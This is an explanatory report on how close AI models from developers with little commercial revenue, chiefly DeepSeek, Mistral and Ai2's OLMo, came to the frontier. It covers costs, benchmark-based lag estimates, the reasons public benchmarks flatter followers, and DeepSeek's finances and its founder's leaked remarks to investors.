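# Near-frontier AI models built by developers with little commercial revenue

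## How a frontier model is made, and what revenue and users add

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in the world at a given date. The best known come from companies that sell access to them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Selling access may help these companies build better models, since customers pay for the next model and their use of the current one can show developers what to fix. But some developers have built strong models while selling little or nothing. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, drew on the fortune of its founder, a hedge-fund manager. The French company Mistral released its first models in 2023 using venture capital, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, relies on philanthropy and grants.

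A near-frontier model trails the most capable public models by about a year or less. We can judge how well developers with little commercial revenue have done by their lag, the number of months between a frontier model first reaching a given score and a follower matching it. How much we can infer from a small lag about the need for customers depends on which stages of development rely on money and users.

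### From raw text to a running service

The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025) divides the making of a generative model into pretraining, post-training and deployment, with data preparation and testing running alongside.

Engineers gather web pages, books, papers and computer code, then use software to remove duplicates, spam and most of the badly written text. This filtering requires chips, and more are needed when an existing model writes synthetic text to fill gaps. Most of the raw material is public. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the most expensive data comes from experts who label and annotate examples, and that private companies usually own it.

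In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. The developer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss at that position is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and large when p is small. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average loss. Pretraining takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months and a few people who know how to keep such a run from failing, but it does not require users.

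Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a training run by dividing its total number of operations by the number one chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly price of a chip. Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At a quarter of that speed and $2 an hour, both within the ranges they assume, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million.

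A pretrained model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with five more questions. Post-training makes it follow instructions, reason and use tools. Paid annotators write good answers for it to imitate. People then compare pairs of its answers and mark the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The main model is trained to raise the score that the second model gives its answers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check answers against known solutions and run programs against tests. The developer has the model try each problem many times and reinforces the attempts that succeed.

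At this stage, a developer can turn records it has kept of real use into training examples. These records include conversations, ratings, and edits that programmers accepted or undid. Users also help with testing. Staff run each candidate model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, but a benchmark covers only the tasks its makers thought to include. A company with customers also sees the tasks that nobody thought of, and it can release two versions and see which one people go back to.

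Before the final training run, which produces the released model, developers run small-scale trials, generate data, and train models that they never release. The price a developer quotes for its final run is therefore a small part of what it spent. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute (chips and the hours of running them) in 2024, and only 9.6% of it on final runs. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and final runs accounted for 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

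Running a trained model for users, called serving, takes chips in proportion to use, whereas training costs the same regardless of how many people use the model. A developer can avoid the cost of serving by publishing the parameters as an open-weight model, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run. The developer then gives up payments from users and most records of use, because those records stay with whoever runs the copies.

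Every stage of making a model needs staff, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) lists recruiting top talent, along with compute, among the largest costs of AI laboratories. AI agents now do much of the routine work, which gives an advantage to whichever developer already has the best model, whether or not it sells that model. In *The Moonshot*, an essay on what a state-backed frontier laboratory would require, Leicht (2026) budgets $3 billion for renting foreign coding agents over the laboratory's first eighteen months and expects established laboratories to be reluctant to sell access to them.

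### The two loops

Laboratories charge businesses for access to their models through programming interfaces, sell subscriptions, and occasionally license a model to another firm. They spend the money on chips and researchers to build a better model, which brings in more revenue. So far, though, revenue alone has not paid for this cycle. Epoch AI, the research group that published Denain and Wu's analysis, reconstructed Anthropic's 2025 accounts from press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year. Revenue was about $4.5 billion. Serving customers cost about $2.7 billion, which left $1.8 billion toward the $4.1 billion spent on compute for developing models. Total expenses were $9.7 billion, and investors paid the difference.

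So even for a very successful seller, sales covered only part of the cost, though they also gave investors a reason to cover the rest. A developer without customers lacks that income and must also find backers who will fund it without evidence of sales. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have added compute faster than the world as a whole because both their revenue and their funding have grown.

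The other loop runs through data. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) sets it out as an equation for the stock D of useful data that a firm holds:

dD/dt = ηQ − μD

Here Q is the amount of use the firm's model gets, η is the rate at which the firm turns records of use into training material, and μ is the rate at which old records lose their value as people's questions change. Q in turn depends on how good the model is, which creates a feedback loop. If use holds steady, the stock of data settles where gain equals decay, at D = ηQ/μ, so a firm with ten times the use ends up with ten times the data. But if the firm loses its users, its stock decays at the rate μ. The market tips towards one winner if the feedback is strong enough, and otherwise several firms survive.

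The result then depends on the size of η, which the equation does not determine. *Regulating Large Language Models* (2024) reports an expert discussion in which some participants feared that popular services would entrench themselves by retraining on user data, while others thought such data was often worth less than people imagine. The equation also omits data from other sources. If a developer buys, generates or borrows examples at a rate P, the stock settles at (ηQ + P)/μ. A developer with no users can then keep up if P is large enough and the examples are good enough.

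### Three claims

The revenue claim is that a developer needs commercial revenue, the money customers pay for its AI products, to approach the frontier. Its proponents argue that costs keep rising and no one else will keep covering them. The rise in costs is hard to dispute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Abecassis and colleagues extrapolate from past growth and project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, though they advise caution with such figures.

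Owners, venture investors, foundations and governments have all paid for a time, and the claim that no one but customers will pay is a guess about their willingness. They could also pay in steps. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would decide on each new computing cluster and each new training run separately, every year or two, much as the European physics laboratory CERN moved from one accelerator to a bigger one. Backers who can stop at each step risk less, but the developer can't count on funding for the next step.

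The user-data claim holds that a developer needs records of use on a mass scale, because good post-training requires feedback that only real use can supply. People often confuse this with the need for revenue, but a developer can collect feedback without selling anything. The French state runs compar:IA, a free service where people put questions to AI models and record which answers they prefer. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the service as non-commercial and says the resulting data is published under open licences. It is unclear whether such a service could gather enough feedback on hard enough tasks. The claim also depends on there being no substitute for real use, and paid annotation, automatic marking and a rival model's outputs might each be one.

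The sufficiency claim is that good researchers with enough chips will reach the frontier, with or without customers. If it is true, anyone with enough capital can get there, since money can buy chips and, with more difficulty, hire researchers.

### What one case can prove

One developer that reached the frontier without revenue is enough to show that revenue was not necessary at the time. It could become necessary later, because costs that a rich founder could pay in 2024 may be beyond any founder in 2028.

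For a model to show that revenue and users are unnecessary, its developer must also have done without the benefits they bring. This is especially hard to establish for user data, because a developer with no users can train its model on a stronger model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Those outputs may reflect what a rival learned from its many millions of users. Such a case shows that a developer doesn't need users of its own, but leaves open whether some developer had to have them.

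Developers also learn from publications, rumours, close study of rivals' products, and news that something works. Denain and Wu reason that followers who learn this way should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take a larger share of their compute. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion because they have only three companies to compare and MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model.

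It is harder to show that compute and talent are sufficient. Suppose twenty developers have the same chips and equally able researchers, and three of them come near the frontier. Anyone who studies only those three will find compute and talent every time and may conclude that they are enough, even though seventeen others had both and failed. Testing the claim therefore requires counting the failures of developers that had both. Several countries have paid for public models of their own, but *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) observes that these efforts split limited resources until none had enough compute for a frontier model. Meta is not a test either, because in Abecassis and colleagues' account it had abundant compute and data but struggled for want of a critical mass of leading researchers. The claim also becomes untestable, and no help in hiring, if observers judge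 researchers to be top talent only after their model succeeds.

The claim that a developer needs revenue to reach the frontier has to be tested separately from the claim that it needs revenue to stay there. One large gift may pay for one good model, but that model falls further behind as soon as competitors release the next generation, and the developer has to raise money again, usually more than before. A developer that reached the frontier without revenue and then fell behind for lack of it would refute the first claim and support the second.

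### Laboratories that would not sell

Governments have begun to plan laboratories that may have few customers or none. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative. According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), it will pool public computing capacity and private investment in a research laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives initial funding of over €1 billion and a start in the second quarter of 2027. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes the laboratory as a planned non-profit with €800 million of private commitments over five years. Those commitments average €160 million a year, in the range of what MiniMax and Z.ai each spent in a year on research and development compute alone, and the laboratory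 will have public computing capacity in addition.

Abecassis and colleagues propose a larger project, a partnership of middle-sized states, and cite DeepSeek and Mistral as proof that careful spending can bring a developer close to the leaders. They see freedom from shareholders as an advantage because the partnership could put its resources into safe and reliable systems. To get feedback, members would share the cost of expert labelling and invite companies to contribute data in return for preferential access. They reject a strategy of following behind the leaders, partly because leading states fund further development with AI revenue that followers lack. But a partnership that gave its models away would lack that revenue too. They assume for illustration that the partnership would license its models, but leave that choice to the founding members.

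*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a European institution would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years and expects revenue to come late. The institution would begin by publishing its models openly. As the models grew more dangerous, it would license them to qualified firms in exchange for funding. Eventually it would serve the most dangerous ones itself, through a product team whose income could exceed the cost of the programme. Public money would therefore have to fund the institution during the years when it is furthest behind. Petropoulos and colleagues are less concerned about user feedback, because they see DeepSeek's success as a sign that progress now depends less on imitating human examples and more on reinforcement learning.

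Leicht addresses the lost revenue most directly. He guesses that a real attempt would cost $500 billion over four years, even after saving on chips for serving customers. A frontier model, once built, "helps for about three months". American companies can reinvest the returns from leading to stay ahead, but a public project would have no comparable market. Leicht proposes that governments be its first customers and, if necessary, steer private firms towards its models, with subsidies for the foreseeable future. He concedes that if the models are second-rate, this policy would force a worse tool on the coalition's own industry.

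Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes removing the competition instead. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the treaty organisation that built a satellite network and paid its member states a return. Members would buy equity, contract the development out to existing companies, and ban frontier training runs outside the project. No rival could then use sales revenue to outspend the project, but the plan needs the United States to agree. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, doubts that a project modelled on CERN could move as fast as a company, and notes that no government or international body was then publicly known to run a frontier effort. The closest evidence on how such a project would perform comes from private developers and non-profits that had little to sell.

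## How close to the frontier these models came

Estimates of how far a model trails the frontier can differ by more than a year depending on the method. Calculating the lag in months requires a common scale for models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score per model. The first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158.

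The gap can also be measured as the difference between the leader's and the follower's scores on a given day. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight model scored on average 8 points below the best closed model (one whose developer keeps its parameters private). Points do not convert into months at a fixed rate, because leaders that improve faster need less time to open the same gap. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

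Neither measure accounts for a model's size, meaning its number of parameters. Large models cost more to train and run, so a developer with little money may try to build the best small model. The model's rank among others of the same size shows whether the developer succeeded.

Evaluators also use tests that developers have never seen, or long practical tasks such as rewriting a program in another programming language. Models behind the frontier usually trail it by more on these than on public exams.

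### Working out DeepSeek-R1's lag

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers, a type OpenAI had introduced with its o1 series. Epoch AI gives R1 a score of 139.9. That is higher than o1-preview (136.0) and the smaller o1-mini (136.7), which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024, and lower than the full o1 (142.8), which it released on 5 December.

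R1 was between one and a half and a little over four months behind the frontier, depending on the starting point. The shorter lag counts from the release of o1, which surpassed R1's level 46 days before R1 came out. The longer one counts from the September models, the best that R1 beat, which were 130 days old by then. Counting from the first better model and from the best model beaten gives a similar range for any other model on the index.

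A third calculation measures how long DeepSeek took to match o1's score. An update to R1 in May 2025 came within a point of it. DeepSeek first passed o1 with V3.2-Exp on 29 September 2025, almost ten months after o1 appeared.

The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's error range is 137.4 to 145.2 for R1 and 139.8 to 148.7 for o1, so the two models may be equally good. Epoch AI therefore recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it wins in at least 5% of the recalculations. For each day, it then finds the last date on which the frontier was not clearly ahead of the best open-weight model and counts the days since. The average gap for January to May 2026 was four months, or six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score. The 5% rule resolves uncertainty in followers' favor, so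 six months is the safer figure for judging whether a follower has caught up.

### Mistral in 2023

Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, scored 111.4 on Epoch AI's index, below OpenAI's models at the time. The two scored versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's cheap general-purpose model, have 114 and 118, and GPT-4 was well ahead of both.

Mistral's model was, however, outstanding for its size of about 7 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 2, the leading open-weight family that summer, scored 98 at 7 billion parameters, 105 at 13 billion and 113 at 70 billion. Mistral's model came within two points of the largest Llama 2 with a tenth of the parameters. This was an achievement for a company only months old, but it is evidence of efficient training, and little evidence of whether Mistral could have built a model to rival GPT-4.

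Mixtral 8x7B followed in December 2023. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token and so needs less computation than its full size suggests. It scored 117.7 on the index, level with the better version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI had launched GPT-3.5 in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. If the first GPT-3.5 was about as good as the later versions, Mixtral was nine to twelve months behind. On the same assumption, Mistral 7B was at least ten months behind, but the index doesn't provide an upper limit because it has no scores for OpenAI's 2022 models.

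Mixtral was therefore only just near-frontier, and only briefly. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, describes Mixtral as gaining on GPT-4 before GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o widened the gap.

The choice of scale also matters more for these early models than for later ones, and it can make the open models of 2023 look close to GPT-3.5 or far from it. SemiAnalysis sets the best result of each era to 100 and then averages four benchmarks. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 75.7 on that scale and the largest Llama 2 scores 39.9, but the two are one to five points apart on Epoch AI's index.

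### DeepSeek from V3 to V4

DeepSeek came much closer. V3, released on 26 December 2024, scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's index, above GPT-4o (about 129) and the first version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) but below o1-preview. It was three and a half to six months behind the frontier. SemiAnalysis found it almost level with GPT-4o, at 94.1 against 95.5. R1, which DeepSeek built by adding reinforcement learning to V3, arrived less than four weeks later and came closer to the frontier than any other DeepSeek model on the index.

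DeepSeek's lag then grew to between seven and a half and eight months. V3.2, from December 2025, was far better than R1, but its score of 146.5 fell between those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, also finds that open models came closest to closed ones around the release of R1.

V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, is estimated to be between two months and two years behind the frontier. The lowest estimate comes from DeepSeek's own technical report, in which V4 Pro performs about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both then about two months old.

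CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested V4 Pro and published its results in May 2026. It put the lag at about eight months, with V4 Pro level with GPT-5 of August 2025. CAISI used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and combined them with a method from educational testing. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

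pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the record of successes and failures, so solving a hard task is stronger evidence of a model's ability than solving an easy one. It then rescales the abilities so that 200 extra points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro has 800 points, Opus 4.6 has 999 and GPT-5.5, the leader at the time, has 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

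DeepSeek and CAISI could disagree so much because V4 Pro's performance relative to Opus 4.6 varied widely between tests. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 by one to five percentage points on three sets of competition mathematics, and came within a point of it on GPQA-Diamond, a widely used public set of science questions. On CAISI's own private test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On the semi-private version of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46% and 63%.

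DeepSeek had a model to promote, and CAISI belongs to a government competing with China, so both had a stake in the results. As precautions, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty installation.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached broadly similar results for cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short security tasks, V4 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also tested whether models could break into a simulated company network by themselves, which took 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4 Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the leaders in cybersecurity, so the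 lag on this task was more than seven months. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall from a lack of hacking skill or from losing its way in a long task.

### What DeepSeek's founder said

The highest estimate of the gap comes from Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, if a leaked transcript of a talk to investors in May 2026 is genuine. News reports differ on the figure. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations by the technology desk of a Chinese news site, gives 12 to 18 months in its opening summary. In the full passage further down, Liang says that DeepSeek may be 12 months behind the United States, then 12 to 18 months, then 6 to 12. He ends by simplifying this to two years behind, with a twentieth of the compute. In the longer transcript, he then restates this as one to two years.

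The quotations "12 to 18 months" and "two years" are therefore both accurate but incomplete, and one to two years is the fairest summary of what Liang Wenfeng said. Even that range is uncertain because, according to 虎嗅网's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026), speech-recognition software produced the text and its figures may be wrong.

Liang was also explaining to investors what he would do with more chips, not reporting a measurement, and a long lag on very little compute suited that argument. He said he aimed to cut the lag to six months and then to three. Elsewhere in the talk he suggested that Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones before the end of 2026, which seems inconsistent with a lag of two years. Both remarks could be true if he was measuring the lag against the largest American models, since a smaller Chinese model could replace the American models that most customers use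 and still be far behind the best. He said the largest American models had about 800 billion parameters in use at a time, compared with tens of billions for Chinese models.

### Why public benchmarks flatter followers

DeepSeek's and CAISI's figures differ by six months on how far V4 Pro trails the frontier, and other comparisons show a similar difference. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that open models trail by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

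Anyone can download a public benchmark, so a developer can train a model directly on its questions. A more respectable method is to generate thousands of similar problems, train on those and keep whichever changes raise the score. The model may then become very good at that kind of problem without becoming equally good at the work the benchmark is supposed to represent. Copies of the questions and answers also spread across the web and can enter the pretraining data by accident.

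Developers also choose which results to publish, and popular tests become too easy. On one of CAISI's mathematics sets, the four models it compared scored between 90% and 100%. A weaker model can match the leader on such a test because the leader has little room to score higher.

Epoch AI accepts that, for these reasons, its own estimate of a four-to-six-month lag is probably too low. It adds that leading companies do not always release their best models. The lag behind the public frontier is therefore shorter than the lag behind the models those companies use internally.

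The best defence of the scores is that models do better with instructions, tools and time limits that suit them, while outside evaluators often use one general set-up for every model. AISI says that its set-up probably underrates open-weight models slightly, and CAISI notes that its scores on a popular software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. This could account for part of the difference between public and private results. But evaluators use the general set-up for closed models too, and it is hard to see how it could account for a six-month gap.

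Another reply is that closed developers can also practise on public tests, so only the extra practice that followers do can distort the comparison. If practice explained all of the followers' progress, they should not gain ground on tests they cannot practise on. But on AISI's security tests, the leading open-weight models lagged by six to ten months in 2025 and by only four to seven months in 2026. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, the researcher Nathan Lambert finds it surprising that the closed models' lead has not grown, given how much more compute their developers have. Lambert also concedes that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores.

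Liang argued in the leaked talk that comparing two models, like comparing two cars, means little unless they cost the same. CAISI compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. In AISI's tests, a task that V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved reliably cost $0.28 with V4 Pro and $12.50 with Opus 4.5. Low prices matter a great deal to customers, but they do not shorten the lag, because no one could have bought V4 Pro's level of ability from DeepSeek at any price when GPT-5 came out.

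The best single estimate of V4 Pro's lag across many kinds of task is about eight months. The two-month figure is fair only for the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report.

### The hard case of OLMo

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) makes its OLMo models fully open by publishing their training data and code as well as their parameters. OLMo 2 32B was the leading fully open model when it came out in March 2025. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) describes the model as the first fully open one to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic benchmarks.

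GPT-4o mini was eight months old, but it was OpenAI's small, cheap model and had never been at the frontier. On Epoch AI's index it scores 127.0, one point above the first GPT-4 of March 2023 and slightly below Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro of February 2024. If OLMo 2 32B was about as good as GPT-4o mini, it was 13 to 24 months behind the frontier, a longer lag than DeepSeek's. By March 2025, reasoning models such as o1 scored 15 points higher than GPT-4o mini.

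The win over GPT-4o mini is also a little doubtful. Ai2 took the OpenAI models' scores from one of its earlier reports, and says that formatting problems caused large drops for some models, including GPT-4o mini, on tests such as DROP, a reading comprehension test. Some of GPT-4o mini's lost marks may therefore reflect the format of its answers rather than its ability.

OLMo 2 32B compares better with models of its own size. It performed about as well as Qwen 2.5 32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released six months earlier, and Ai2 says OLMo cost a third as much to train. At 32 billion parameters, a non-profit could therefore come within six months of a large commercial developer, but the best models of the day outperformed every model of that size.

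Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025. Its largest version again had 32 billion parameters, and Ai2 compared it mainly with open-weight models of similar size, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. The much larger Qwen3 235B, released in April 2025, scored 139.7 on Epoch AI's index, below o1. If Olmo 3 was no better than Qwen3 235B, it was at least eleven months behind the frontier.

If near-frontier means within about a year of the frontier, OLMo 2 32B does not qualify and Olmo 3 is at best a borderline case. Being the best fully open model does not show that a developer without revenue can approach the frontier, because the other fully open models are not near it either. It is still a real distinction, and may be the only one that matters to researchers who need to inspect training data.

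### The end of 2026

The most recent figures describe open-weight models in general. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka compared models using benchmark scores collected by the firm Artificial Analysis. He calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

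These figures are a poor guide to developers with little revenue, because Moonshot sells access to its models and Amazon is one of the largest companies in the world. A three-month lag shows how close a company can come to the frontier while publishing its parameters, but not whether it could do so without customers. For DeepSeek, CAISI's estimate of eight months, measured in the spring, is a better guide than Raschka's estimate of three.

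The table lists the models in order of release. The lags for V3, R1 and V3.2 come from Epoch AI's scores and are measured from the two starting points used for R1. The lags for the Mistral and OLMo models depend on the assumptions described above.

| Model | Released | Nearest commercial equal | Lag behind the public frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | None (below GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 10 months or more |
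| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 to 12 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4o | 3.5 to 6 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Between o1-preview and o1 | 1.5 to 4 months |
| OLMo 2 32B | March 2025 | GPT-4o mini | 13 to 24 months |
| Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | Qwen3 32B (similar size) | 11 months or more |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 | 7.5 to 8 months |
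| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5 | 8 months (CAISI); 2 months on DeepSeek's own figures |

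## DeepSeek: three years on its founder's money

DeepSeek came closest to the frontier with R1 in January 2025, when it had taken no outside investment and had earned very little from its models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, covered the company's costs with money he had made in finance until DeepSeek opened its first funding round in April 2026.

### A hedge fund with 10,000 chips

Liang made that money at High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that uses computer models to choose its trades and ranked among the four largest Chinese funds of its kind. Analysts valued it at $8 billion around the end of 2024, which probably means the money it managed, most of which belonged to clients. The owners of a fund keep the fees, usually a small percentage of the money managed each year plus a larger share of any gains. High-Flyer is private, so outsiders can only guess at its profits. For example, a manager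 that charges 1% a year and a fifth of the gains would collect $240 million on $8 billion in a year when the fund rose 10%.

High-Flyer used AI chips for its own trading models, and from 2021 it built up a stock of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, then the standard chip for training AI. No other Chinese company outside the big technology groups had so many. High-Flyer bought them before ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush for such chips and the United States restricted their sale to China in the autumn of 2022. This gave DeepSeek an advantage, because a Chinese start-up with the same money in 2023 would have found the chips much harder to buy.

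In May 2023 High-Flyer named its new, separate organisation for large models DeepSeek. According to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), the aim was to reproduce ChatGPT and then move on to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can. At the time, many Chinese start-ups were changing course or pulling out because larger companies had entered the field.

For the claim that a developer needs commercial revenue, High-Flyer's profits count as an owner's capital rather than as DeepSeek's revenue. High-Flyer's clients paid fees for investment returns. None of the money came from people who used DeepSeek's models, and none of it depended on whether the models were any good.

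### Three refusals

DeepSeek's policy in its first three years was not to raise money, list on a stock exchange or organise itself around selling products.

DeepSeek never applied the last of these strictly. It sold access to its models through an API, which lets customers' software call a model for a fee per token. In May 2024 it priced its V2 model at 1 yuan (about 14 cents) per million tokens, roughly a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba soon cut their own prices. Some of the larger companies were selling at a loss, but DeepSeek made a profit even at 1 yuan because V2 needed much less memory and computation per token than comparable models. Still, DeepSeek did not choose what to build based on what customers would pay for.

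The policy came under the most pressure after R1. DeepSeek released a free chatbot app in January 2025, and before the end of the month it was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. It soon had millions of users, and investors were asking to buy in. Nover's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment* cites a March 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Liang was turning them away because he worried their money might change DeepSeek's practice of giving its models away.

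V3 and R1 are evidence against the claim that a developer needs mass user data. DeepSeek finished V3 before its app existed and released R1 within days of the app's launch. It already had a website and some API customers, but no mass user base from which either model could have learned. V3.2 and V4 are weaker evidence because they came after millions of people had used the chatbot.

### The $562,027 that DeepSeek did not receive

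At the end of February 2025, DeepSeek measured one day's traffic to V3 and R1 and published the result on GitHub. Serving the models cost $87,072, assuming a rent of $2 an hour for each H800 chip. That is 43,536 chip-hours, or about 1,800 chips running for 24 hours. If DeepSeek had charged R1's API price for every token, it would have received $562,027 and made a profit of 545% on the cost.

Over a year, the daily figure would come to about $205 million. It was theoretical income, though ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* treats it as what the API earned. DeepSeek stated in the same note that its actual revenue was "substantially lower", as Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* and The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* reported at the time. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives DeepSeek's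 reasons: V3 was much cheaper than R1, the app and website were free, and API customers got a discount at night.

The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* cites two people who knew the company's finances and reports revenue of $70.7 million for the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times the total for 2025. On that basis, Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts 2025 revenue at about $7 million, which is 3% of the theoretical sum.

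If the traffic on that February day was typical, serving V3 and R1 cost about $32 million a year, more than four times what DeepSeek took in. The company made a good profit on paying users but lost money on its users as a whole. Its net loss for 2025 was 935 million yuan, or about $140 million, so sales covered roughly a twentieth of its expenses. DeepSeek released R1 at the start of that year and V3.2 at the end, and customers can have paid for only a small part of the work on either model.

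### What Liang told investors

On 20 May 2026, during DeepSeek's first funding round, Liang talked to investors online for almost four hours. A transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed it, but one of the company's institutional investors verified the contents for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (NBD) (李 and 温, 2026, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*).

In the version published by the financial site Gelonghui, Liang says that the founders never set out to make money or list the company, and that anyone who wanted this would not have joined. He presents the refusals as a strategy, which he calls restraint. He reasons that AI might account for a tenth of the economy, and that nobody will be allowed to keep that much. A company that hopes to take 5% of the world's output will lose to one content with 1%, which will lose to one content with 0.1%, and so on until the share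 is too small to sustain a company. Liang thinks a developer that charges little and publishes its models is more likely to reach AGI, because it makes fewer enemies and attracts people who care about the work.

This argument depends on the modest company's model being as good as the greedy company's. If the greedy company spends its larger profits on better models, customers may pay its prices anyway, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers have done. Restraint also doesn't pay for chips in the meantime, and it worked for DeepSeek because Liang was funding the company.

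Liang applied the same reasoning to the users who arrived in early 2025, whom DeepSeek had not planned for. He told the investors that the company could have spent heavily to compete with ByteDance for them. But he compared consumer traffic to sesame seeds, and the larger opportunities he expected later to watermelons. DeepSeek ran the chatbot as cheaply as it could. At one stage it had not wanted to maintain the service at all, but the users would not leave. Liang called them "pure cost" for the time being, though he thought they might one day be useful in a way he could not yet specify.

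That description is weak evidence against the user-data claim. A developer that valued its users' conversations as training material would be unlikely to describe them that way, but Liang was defending a decision not to spend money on consumers, and elsewhere in the talk he named high-quality labelled data as one of the main things DeepSeek lacked.

### The ten-month rule

Liang said DeepSeek sets its API prices so that a newly bought server earns back its purchase price in about ten months, which he equated with a sixfold profit. The two figures are consistent if DeepSeek writes a server off over five years, one of the two periods he mentioned. At that rate, a server brings in six times its purchase price over its 60-month life, so the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving, is 1 − 1/6, or 83%.

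Other evidence closely matches this, which also makes the transcript more likely to be genuine. The note from February 2025 implies revenue of 6.5 times cost for tokens sold at R1's price, a margin of about 85%. People with knowledge of DeepSeek's finances told The Information that its API had a gross margin of 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026.

Liang said the price was well below the one that would have earned the most. Demand hardly responded to price at that level, so doubling the price would have nearly doubled revenue. DeepSeek had once cut a model's price to a quarter of its launch price, and employees cheered in the company's group chat.

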